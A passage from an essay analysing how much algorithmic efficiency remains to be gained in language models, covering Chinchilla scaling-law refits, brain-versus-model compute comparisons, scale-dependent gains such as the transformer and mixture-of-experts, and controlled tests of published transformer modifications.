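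DeepSeek-V3, released soon afterwards in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a twelfth of Llama's compute, yet its developers reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks. Some of the advantage probably came from data. Even so, 12× is more than Nesov and the essay's author expected when they agreed that no leading company had secret methods worth more than about 2×, though it is far short of 200×.

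The two drew opposite conclusions from the companies' apparent lack of secrets. Nesov thought that if a far better method were available, someone would have used it. The essay's author suspected that researchers at the large companies look only at designs very close to what already works, perhaps sensibly, since scaling is a safer way to make progress. A commenter on another post added that a slightly better architecture can't displace one that everybody understands, so a researcher with a choice will usually modify the transformer instead of building something new. This would leave gains of 10% or 20% unused, but it explains less well why anyone would ignore a gain of 10×.

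The author also argued that published papers contain an "innovation overhang" of valuable ideas that would emerge from combining existing results nobody has yet put together. Most combinations are indeed untested. Ten thousand papers form about 50 million pairs, and at $100,000 for a proper test, trying them all would cost $5 trillion. But improvements often overlap when researchers combine them, and Nesov added that many shrink or disappear at larger scale. The overhang's value depends on how well people or AI systems can pick out promising combinations before paying to test them.

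### How much loss is left to remove

A scaling law gives another way to estimate the room left. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results of several hundred training runs. L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss that comes from having a finite model, and the third is the loss that comes from having finite data.

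Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for most of these runs from one of the paper's graphs, refitted the formula and got different constants. They also found the original error margins implausibly narrow. Margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably carried out fewer than 500.

Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the two fits give these results, in nats:

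| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.083 | 482.0/N^0.348 = 0.081 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.163 | 2,085.4/D^0.366 = 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible share of the total | 13% | 8% |

The two fits give similar totals because both have to match the same measurements, but they divide the total differently. The reducible part is more than a third smaller in the replication, and nearly all of that difference is in the data term. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13 nats, almost as much as the entire reducible loss in the replication.

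The replication is probably more reliable, and Chinchilla's balance of model size and data supports it. For a fixed budget, the split between model size and data is best when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. With the replication's constants, both products are about 0.028, so Chinchilla's split is almost exactly optimal, as its designers intended. With the original constants, the products are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the designers should have trained a smaller model on more data.

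Loss can be converted into compute by assuming that training compute is C = 6ND and that developers always choose the best split between N and D. N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), so both terms in the formula shrink at the same rate, C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The original constants give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. The replication's exponent is 0.178, which lowers the figure to about 49 times. The figure is very sensitive to the exponent, and would be about 1,700 times if the exponent were 0.093.

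Little reducible loss remains, and a new architecture that doubled efficiency would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.02 nats. But the formula leaves plenty of room for gains in compute efficiency. A thousandfold gain would lower the loss by 0.11 to 0.16 nats and still leave about a third of the reducible loss. The optimists' large numbers are therefore compatible with the scaling law, although the law is no evidence that any design would achieve them.

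The floor is even less informative about other architectures. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself, the loss that a perfect predictor would still suffer. But they estimate E by extending a curve through the results of transformers, so it also includes any error that transformers of this kind would still make with unlimited size and data, and the fit can't separate the two. If someone fitted the same formula to models that see only the previous ten words, the floor would be the unpredictability of the next word given those ten, and a model that reads whole pages would achieve a lower loss. Similarly, a design that makes better use of distant text could get below the transformer's fitted floor. A true minimum exists, because no model can predict what the preceding text leaves undetermined, but nobody knows what it is.

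### The human brain as an existence proof

Scaling laws can't rule out a much better learner, and optimists often point to animal and human brains as existing examples. *A path to human autonomy* cites the learning rates of animals as a reason to think that deep learning is far from optimal. The usual comparison is with people. One commenter estimates that a person takes in about a billion tokens of language by adulthood, while Llama 3 405B learned from about 15 trillion, or 15,000 times as many.

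The brain also does much more computation per token, as Nesov pointed out. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, a brain would perform about 6×10²³ operations in twenty years, nearly the same as Chinchilla's training run. This works out to 6×10¹⁴ operations per token of language, about 250 times as many as Llama used.

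These figures give a rough compute-equivalent gain. In the Chinchilla formula, making every token as useful as k tokens has the same effect as multiplying compute by k, if developers rebalance model size and data. If each token also takes c times as much compute to process, the net gain is k/c. Taken at face value, the comparison gives 15,000/250, or about 60×. With Carlsmith's lowest value the gain would be about 6,000×, and with his highest the brain would be slightly less efficient than Llama. The brain is therefore strong evidence that a learner can manage with far less text, but weaker evidence that it can manage with far less compute.

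Even the 60× figure is based on the false assumption that the two learners end up equally good at the same thing. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that people predicted the next token of web text less accurately than even fairly small language models. The brain therefore doesn't outperform language models on training loss, the measure that architecture researchers usually minimise. People are better at learning a new skill from a few examples, which training loss measures poorly. Language models also absorb encyclopaedic knowledge in many languages, and some of their extra data goes towards that.

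Children and language models also learn from different data. Children see, hear and touch things, choose what to pay attention to, and find out immediately when they are wrong. If their senses supply most of the useful information, the billion-token figure understates how much data a person learns from. Nesov counters that people blind from birth become fully intelligent without sight, the largest of these sources. This suggests that vision isn't essential, but blind children still hear, touch and act on the world, which a model trained on text alone can't do.

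Another objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold at most 750 megabytes. That is far too little to record the strengths of roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so whatever evolution discovered about learning must be fairly compact, more like an architecture and learning rules than a trained model. Optimists can take this as evidence that a short description of a much better learner exists.

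Despite his low estimate of past gains, Byrnes expects a different paradigm to need very little compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* refers readers to *Foom & Doom 1* for this view. The latter revisits an old scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligent system, a "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes regards the cortex as the main source of human intelligence, and as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. One commenter replied that the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, which is build a large predictive model of the world. If so, the brain's ability to learn from so little data may come from outside the cortex, or from details that nobody has identified.

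A short description can also be very hard to find. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit descriptions, and almost all are useless. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain from the first nervous systems, testing each variation over an animal's whole lifetime. Researchers can work faster because they can reason about why a design fails and copy the parts of the brain they understand. But decades of neuroscience have not produced a learning rule that beats the usual training methods on language, so the brain's existence is very weak evidence of how easily anyone could find a similar design.

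## The case that the remaining gains show only at large scale

A design whose advantage appears only in large training runs could be simple to describe and may already have been published. Its advantage would have to grow with compute, and scaling laws give the exact condition for that.

### When a gain grows with compute

Let the reducible loss be aC^(−α) for an old design and bC^(−β) for a new one. Here α and β are the scaling exponents of the two designs, not the constants in the Chinchilla formula. If the old design uses compute C, the new one matches it with an amount C₂ that satisfies

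bC₂^(−β) = aC^(−α)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/C₂, which works out to

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is therefore constant when the exponents α and β are equal, grows with compute when β is larger, and shrinks when β is smaller, as it does for some optimisers. When the gain shrinks, a change that helps small models eventually harms large ones.

A small difference in scaling exponents can mislead a researcher. Suppose the old design has an exponent of 0.093, the new one has 0.100, and their curves cross at 10²⁰ operations. In a test at 10¹⁸ operations, the new design is only 0.72 times as efficient as the old one, so most researchers would drop it. At 2×10²⁴ operations, it is twice as efficient.

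### One large change and several small ones

The main evidence that real designs differ in this way comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They first replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer, one at a time, with older equivalents. The gated feed-forward network gave a gain of 1.17×, and the newer way of marking positions gave 1.44×. Normalising before each part of the layer instead of after it gave 1.87×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

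They then built a 2017-style transformer by reverting four of these choices together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55× as efficient, but they measured only 1.33×. The shortfall was similar in their comparison with the LSTM (21.7× predicted, 7.9× measured). Their explanation is that an old component can do worse inside a modern design than in its original one, so swapping components one by one exaggerates the value of each modern component.

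In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents. They trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of widths, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the 2017-style one, which they regard as nearly identical. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so its compute disadvantage grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 nats to 29× at a lower target loss.

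The fitted coefficients are 39.7 for the LSTM and 86.2 for the modern transformer. Putting these into the formula gives the second column below. The third column shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with the stated amount.

| Compute (operations) | Gain if the LSTM uses this compute | Gain if the transformer uses this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 15× |
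| 10¹⁸ | 26× | 90× |
| 10²⁰ | 90× | 540× |
| 10²² | 340× | 3,200× |

Both columns describe the same two curves, but they differ almost tenfold at 10²² operations. A single number for a scale-dependent gain means little unless the reader also knows the compute budget and which design uses it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gains for 2023 starting from the transformer's compute. By their trend, leading models that year used about 10²² operations. They estimate a 352× gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, and a total gain of 3,360× with the Chinchilla correction and smaller improvements included.

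### Reading the 22,000× estimate again

The experiments account for all but a factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000× improvement between 2012 and 2023 implied by the work of Ho and colleagues. The remainder could come from better data, better tokenisers or many small changes that nobody measured. Most of the explained improvement comes from one architecture change and one correction to the balance of model size and data.

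Ho and colleagues assumed a steady yearly rate of progress, but they knew that progress might instead change the scaling exponents. Three of the roughly 90 versions they compared allowed for different kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. Those three explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, while the preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91%. The historical data are too noisy to distinguish a steady flow of inventions from a few inventions that become more valuable as compute grows.

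Gundlach and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In it, a company trains the same modern transformer, with mixture-of-experts, every year, increasing its compute 4.2-fold each time but inventing no new algorithms. Measured against an LSTM, the company's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. The growth rate is zero when the baseline is a transformer without mixture-of-experts, because the gain from adding it stays at an assumed 2×.

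The historical rate of improvement can therefore be high even if nothing improves on current designs. As far as small experiments can show, this fits the pessimists' view that one big architectural step was followed by little else.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. With 40 training tokens per parameter, and six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 2×10¹⁷ operations, and the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷. The 3,360× estimate implies that an LSTM would need nearly 4×10²⁵ operations to match a leading model of 2023, about as many as it took to train Llama 3 405B. This assumes that the LSTM's curve holds for more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

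Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The abstract they submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930×, about twice their revised figure.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the LSTM. The learning rate was tuned carefully, with eight rates tried at each of 11 sizes for every architecture. But most of the LSTM's other settings came from a 2017 paper on much smaller datasets, and one of them was badly wrong for this purpose. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling up would take about 8× the compute,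 which is as large as the entire gap with the transformer at the easier loss target. Since this one setting mattered so much, the others are unlikely to all be close to ideal.

The LSTMs had only one layer. That was reasonable for the experiment, since a two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but it's a weak basis for predicting the best LSTM someone could build with a billion times the compute. Training also backpropagated gradients through only 32 tokens in the LSTMs, compared with 128 in the transformers. Every model read sequences of just 128 tokens, so the results don't show which designs scale well on long inputs.

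Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that supports the direction of the result, since transformers there also had a steeper exponent than LSTMs. Another study they cite, on models that mix LSTM and transformer components, found little difference in how performance scaled with data. It is fairly safe to conclude that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but whether it had reached a factor of hundreds or tens of thousands by 2023 is unknown.

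The near-identical exponents of the two transformers also warrant some caution. They differ by 0.004, which imperfect tuning could easily explain. If the difference is real, however, the gain from the post-2017 changes would be about 2.2 times as large at 10²⁴ operations as at 10¹⁶, and the measured 1.33× would become roughly 3×. Experiments of this size can separate an LSTM from a transformer, but they can't show whether the gain from the post-2017 changes stays at 1.33× or rises above 2× in the largest runs.

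### Which gains would a small test have missed?

The transformer is a poor example of a gain that shows only at large scale. It was already well ahead of the LSTM in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared. Their curves for the two architectures, extended to smaller scales, cross near 10¹³ operations, which an H100 chip can perform in about a hundredth of a second. The crossing point can be higher on other tasks, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale. But for language, a small experiment would have been enough to show that the transformer was better, though it would have greatly understated its advantage.

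The Chinchilla correction is a much better example of a gain that small tests would miss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct and working out how much compute the older Kaplan rule wastes. Their equation gives a gain of 1.0× at 10¹⁹ operations, 3.4× at 10²² and 7× at 10²³, so a researcher comparing the two rules at 10¹⁹ operations would have found no reason to prefer either. But the gain came from choosing the model's size differently, so it isn't a precedent for gains from architecture.

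Mixture-of-experts may be one such gain. Gundlach and colleagues took their 2× estimate from the literature because routing tokens to experts is hard to get right in tiny models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies with much higher estimates, 7× at 10²² operations and 20× at 10²⁰. In both, the gain over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree too much for either number to be reliable. But if even the lower one is about right, the allowance of 2× to 3× in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is too small, and architecture research since 2018 has found at least one change worth far more than a doubling.

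*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tried to observe hidden gains directly by sorting past advances into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute. The second group contains the transformer (20–50×), mixture-of-experts (7–11×), sparse attention (4.8–7×) and multi-query attention, which mainly saves memory. Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The 20–50× estimate comes from the translation results in the original transformer paper, but those results are consistent with almost any figure.

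They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and compared how many steps each version needed to reach a given loss.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
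| The two previous changes plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The changes in the first two rows hurt the small model and nearly break even in the larger one, which looks like what the third position predicts. However, two sizes are very weak evidence for a trend, and neither change shows a benefit at either size. The numbers are also inconsistent, because in the larger model both kinds of attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's own definition should make their gains at least 1×. Counting steps also ignores the compute that sparse attention saves on each step, which is the reason to use it.

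The changes in the last three rows are classified as helping equally at every scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If results at two sizes are enough to show that sparse attention becomes more valuable with compute, they also show that these changes become less valuable.

Researchers who rely on small tests will also keep some bad ideas, as well as discard some good ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets but hurts at large enough ones. Some architecture changes also train well in small models but become unstable at around 3 billion parameters.

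### What it costs to find out

Researchers can detect a better exponent without training a frontier model. In a series of runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, the three smaller runs together add only 11% to the compute used by the largest. In the earlier example, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.100, the ratio between the two reducible losses changes by 1.6% for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 5% over this range. The main difficulty is tuning both designs equally well at each size, because a baseline tuned slightly worse in the larger runs would produce the same pattern.

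Henry Josephson, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments, is more pessimistic about small tests. In his guest post for Epoch AI, he attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to advances that depend on compute, and concludes that access to large amounts of compute is a major research advantage. The 99% largely reflects the importance of the transformer, however, because he acknowledges that nearly all the examples his team found were the transformer or its derivatives.

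Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper that introduced compute-equivalent gain, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He added that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can afford fewer frontier-scale experiments as the frontier moves up. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading company's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains but more than most outsiders can afford.

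Josephson and Davidson disagree less than they seem to. If Josephson is right about the size of the experiments, such discoveries are still cheap compared with the runs they improve, and Davidson is right that nobody needs a frontier-scale run to make them. Academics lose out, because their budgets may not cover experiments large enough to show a good design's advantage.

Barnett's catalogue of innovations shows how much compute it took to develop them. All the models trained for the original transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations, and the researchers trained each one on a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, published in 2024, took 1.2×10²³, about 3,000 times as much. Its multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache, took 1.6×10²³. These amounts are 4% and 5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A change that doubled the efficiency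 of that run would have saved about 1.6×10²⁴ operations, at least ten times the compute used to develop either innovation.

Barnett expects the median compute used to develop innovations that need significant compute to reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, if it keeps growing at the measured rate of about 2.5-fold a year. This growth could mean that the remaining good ideas show their value only at larger scale, or equally that researchers run bigger experiments because they have more chips. Barnett notes that they could probably have managed with less. His totals also leave out much of the later work that confirmed an idea in large models. They measure the compute researchers used, and finding the next such idea may require much more or much less.

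### What follows if most gains depend on scale

Forethought describes two ways to picture the supply of ideas. If gains don't depend on scale, researchers draw from a single pool, and an idea is worth the same whenever they find it. If gains do depend on scale, each increase in compute opens a new pool, and an idea found later, when training runs are larger, can be worth far more than it would be today. In that case, heavy exploration of the old pools is weak evidence about what the new ones contain.

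Estimates of past progress depend on the compute at which it is measured. Using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought compares a 21,400× gain between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, with a 155× gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. These gains correspond to efficiency doubling about every 7 months and about every 13 months, respectively. Nearly all of the 155× gain comes from the transformer, so the doubling rate from later advances alone would be much slower.

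If compute stopped growing, progress would not necessarily be slow from then on. Forethought points out that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress in future, but that if each level of compute has its own pool of ideas, the past is also a worse guide to what researchers would find at today's level. These measurements all concern pretraining loss. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to depend on scale as well, but no one has measured its gain as a function of compute.

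The same reasoning limits how long a large gain could stay hidden. As experiments grow, researchers need less skill to notice a scale-dependent improvement. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a very poor implementation would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×. Companies that run large experiments every week should therefore find such gains fairly soon. But this applies only to designs that someone tries at scale, and a company has little reason to run a large experiment on an idea that has failed in every small one.

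## Whether published improvements survive controlled tests

Researchers who propose a change to the transformer usually test it themselves, in their own code and against a baseline they choose. A gain found this way may come from the change, better tuning or luck. Training many published designs with the same code, data and settings is a fairer test. Three teams have published large tests of this kind since 2021.

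### The 2021 comparison

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared 51 transformer variants with a baseline of 223 million parameters. The baseline was close to the 2017 design, except that it normalised before each part of the layer and used a newer method to encode token positions. They trained every model to fill in missing passages in 34 billion tokens of web text. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, held either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly equal.

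Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Of the eight that lowered it by more than 0.02 nats, five used gated feed-forward networks and three used mixture-of-experts or similar designs. The best gated network lowered the loss by 0.049 nats without noticeably slowing training. That is about ten times the noise floor of 0.005 nats that the team measured on shorter runs. A simpler form of normalisation lowered the loss by 0.017 nats and sped up training by 5%. Gated networks and this normalisation are now standard, so later tests start from a better baseline.

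Most of the bigger redesigns did worse than the baseline. Several of the exceptions had been developed in the same codebase the team used for the test, which suggests that results depend on implementation details. Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the poor results, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

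Lack of tuning is harder to dismiss as a reason the variants did poorly. Narang and colleagues tried 25 settings for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and only two beat the default. The best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without much retuning. But the transformer itself might not meet that standard, since Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale it up with plain stochastic gradient descent. Narang and colleagues also made exceptions, switching to a different optimiser for variants that did much better with it.

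### Rankings that change with size

A test at one size can also mislead, because the ranking of architectures can change with size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained about 100 models from ten architecture families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, had a loss 0.02 nats lower than the plain transformer's. At the largest size compared, its loss was 0.06 nats higher, though it had 2.2 billion parameters and the plain transformer had 2.9 billion.

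The Performer, an early form of subquadratic attention, scaled badly. Its loss fell by 2.7% between 224 million and 739 million parameters, compared with 8.4% for the plain transformer. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each model family's results and found that the plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

A steeper line doesn't always mean a better design, however. A transformer with a mixture of softmaxes, which combines several probability distributions to predict each token, had a lower loss than the plain transformer at all five sizes. Its slope was still lower (0.43 against 0.54), partly because it started ahead and partly because its largest version used more arithmetic. Gated networks beat the plain transformer by 0.12 nats at the smallest size and by 0.04 to 0.05 nats at the next three, then tied with it at the largest.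 At 223 million parameters, the plain transformer would have needed about 1.4× the arithmetic to match them, judging by how much it gained from its next increase in size. The tie might mean that the gain disappears with scale, but it could also be noise, since each size was run only once. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up their largest mixture-of-experts model poorly.

Loss could be misleading too. An MLP-Mixer, which mixes tokens with fixed learned weights instead of attention, reached a loss of 1.73 with 739 million parameters, slightly better than the 1.75 of a transformer with 223 million. But after further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Mixer scored 52 and the transformer 84. Many of these tests require comparing two pieces of text, and Tay and colleagues suggest that designs without attention between the two texts aren't equipped for that.

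### The 2026 update

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas. It tested a modern baseline and 19 modified versions of it. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7×10²⁰ operations. All 20 used the same learning rate, data and other settings.

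The main measure was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks covering common sense, science, reading and general knowledge. Three baseline runs with different random seeds averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues used that standard deviation as their estimate of noise, and divided each model's difference from the baseline by it to get a z-score. They then trained 13 of the configurations at 3 billion parameters.

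| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B (points) | z | Difference at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward network | +0.67 | +3.2 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each part | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
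| ReLU² | Uses a simpler feed-forward network with no gate | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces attention to distracting tokens | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different gate to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines two changes above | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.50 | −2.5 | Not run |
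| LayerScale | Starts each part's contribution near zero | −0.91 | −4.4 | Not run |
| Hyper-Connections (simplified) | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | −9.8 | Diverged |
| Attention Residuals (adapted) | Lets each layer choose among earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Adjusts attention's sharpness to the input length | −6.21 | −29.9 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Sets each attention weight independently | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

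The other five changes were within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters. If a z-score beyond 2 in either direction counts as a real effect, six of the 19 changes appeared to help and six appeared to hurt. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for testing so many changes at once, only Softpick and HybridNorm still appeared to help. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps on all three seeds.

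It's hard to say how much extra compute would produce the same gains. Softpick's loss was only 0.008 nats below the baseline's, a reduction that would take about 7% more compute by the refitted Chinchilla formula. But its benchmark gain of 0.9 points is more than half of what the baseline gained from growing to 3 billion parameters. These results differ too much for both measures to be good guides to efficiency. The benchmark average also doesn't separate models well at this size. The baseline scored 27% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

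### How many of the gains are noise?

Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from three runs, which can easily agree more closely than usual by luck and so inflate every z-score. If they had known the true size of the noise, a change with no effect would have had a z-score beyond 2 about 5% of the time. With the noise estimated from three runs, Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom gives a rate of 1 − 2/√6, or 18%, and allowing for uncertainty in the baseline's average raises it to 23%. Nineteen changes with no effect would therefore produce about four such scores on average.

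The correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance threshold by 19. Under the t distribution, a single run would then need a z-score of more than about 22 to be significant. Only sigmoid attention, SSMax and Attention Residuals are that far from the baseline, and all three did worse than the baseline. By this calculation, none of the improvements is statistically significant.

That is too harsh, because Zhao and colleagues also trained QK-Norm and Softpick with three seeds each. If we assume all three designs are equally noisy, we can pool the nine runs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points with six degrees of freedom. Softpick then remains significant after the correction, with a corrected p-value of about 0.01, but HybridNorm doesn't, at about 0.24. The evidence at 1.2 billion parameters therefore supports one improved design, not two. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge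 that intervals from three seeds are too narrow and that some borderline verdicts could change.

Even this noise estimate may be too low. The paper's main text describes seeds that change both the initial parameters and the order of the training data, but an appendix describes the order as fixed. If the appendix is right, the estimate omits variation from data order. One of the 19 changes caps attention scores at a level they almost never reach, so it is practically another baseline run, yet it scored 0.25 points above the baseline's average. Two of the six apparent improvers beat that run by less than 0.25 points.

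All seven improvers that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, but Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run would make all seven look better. If the eight designs were equally good, the baseline would still come last one time in eight. The average gain of the seven also rose from 0.50 points to 1.17. The changes may help more at larger scale, or the baseline may have scored about 0.7 points too low. An error that large would be more than three times the noise floor at 1.2 billion parameters, so it's unlikely to be the whole explanation unless larger models are noisier.

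The ranking of the seven changed a lot between the two sizes. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from sixth to first. This is unsurprising, since the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Eight more runs at 1.2 billion parameters would have given the other four apparent improvers three seeds each. Zhao and colleagues didn't have the compute for them, although by their estimates all eight would have taken less running time than a single run at 3 billion.

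### Good loss, bad answers

Sigmoid attention is the most surprising failure. In standard attention, the softmax function makes the weights add up to one, so raising one token's weight lowers the others. Sigmoid attention calculates each weight separately. Its final loss was 2.547 nats, only 2.4% above the baseline's 2.489, but its benchmark average was 32%, compared with 48% for the baseline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on loss to judge changes to attention.

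They attribute the failure to a loss of focus. Without competition between tokens, attention may spread too thinly to pick out one particular earlier word. LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, often requires this, and accuracy on it fell from 42% to almost zero.

But the explanation can't account for the whole drop. Zhao and colleagues report that the other 11 benchmarks lost 3 to 8 points each. Even if all of them had lost 8, the average would have fallen by less than 11 points, but it fell by 16. The 32% average is also close to the roughly 30% expected from guessing on this mix of tests, which would be strange for a model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline.

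The cause may be input length. Sigmoid attention divides each weight by the sequence length. All the training and validation sequences had 1,024 tokens, but most benchmark questions are much shorter. If the evaluation code used the actual length, a 100-token question would produce weights about ten times as large as any at the same position in training. SSMax, the other design whose loss looked much better than its benchmark results, also has the length in its formula. But Softpick does too, and it did well, so this explanation remains a guess. Running the benchmarks with the length fixed at 1,024 would test it.

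The loss results were also less reassuring than they sound. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a baseline model could match sigmoid attention's loss with about 1.6 times less compute. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different chips, its loss changed by 0.015 nats, a quarter of sigmoid attention's deficit. That deficit is large enough relative to the noise to reject sigmoid attention on loss alone. Softpick and QK-Norm beat the baseline by only 0.008 and 0.012 nats, less than the change from retraining, so their lower losses are weak evidence of improvement. The MLP-Mixer in the 2022 study is a better example than sigmoid attention of a design that looks acceptable on loss but fails at other tasks.

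### Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals

Two of the changes that failed have since been adopted in large models. Both alter the residual connection, which normally keeps a single running total:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

where F is the computation in layer l. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced this single stream with n parallel ones, usually four:

X_(l+1) = A·X_l + b·F(c·X_l)

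Here X holds the n streams, c combines them into one input for the layer, b distributes the layer's output among them, and A mixes the streams with each other. c, b and A are all learned and can depend on the input. The layer's own computation stays the same size, so the change adds very little arithmetic.

Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained models on 500 billion tokens with and without the change. The change lowered validation loss by 0.030 nats in a model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.022 nats in one with 7 billion. A mixture-of-experts model reached a given loss 1.8 times faster with it. That figure probably overstates the compute-equivalent gain, because small models trained on so much text learn little from more of it. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about 1.85 times as many tokens to lower its loss by 0.022 nats without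 the change, but a model 45% larger would have done it with the same text. The gain is therefore closer to 1.45× for a developer who can choose the model's size.

Zhao and colleagues tested a different design under the same name. Their code couldn't give the modification access to each layer's input, so they used two streams, one a slow-moving average of earlier outputs, and left out the learned mixing. Two sets of experiments suggest the mixing is the most important part. When Zhu and colleagues stopped training the matrices that mix and combine the streams, about 70% of the gain disappeared. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a total gain of 0.027 nats, 0.022 of it from the matrix A alone.

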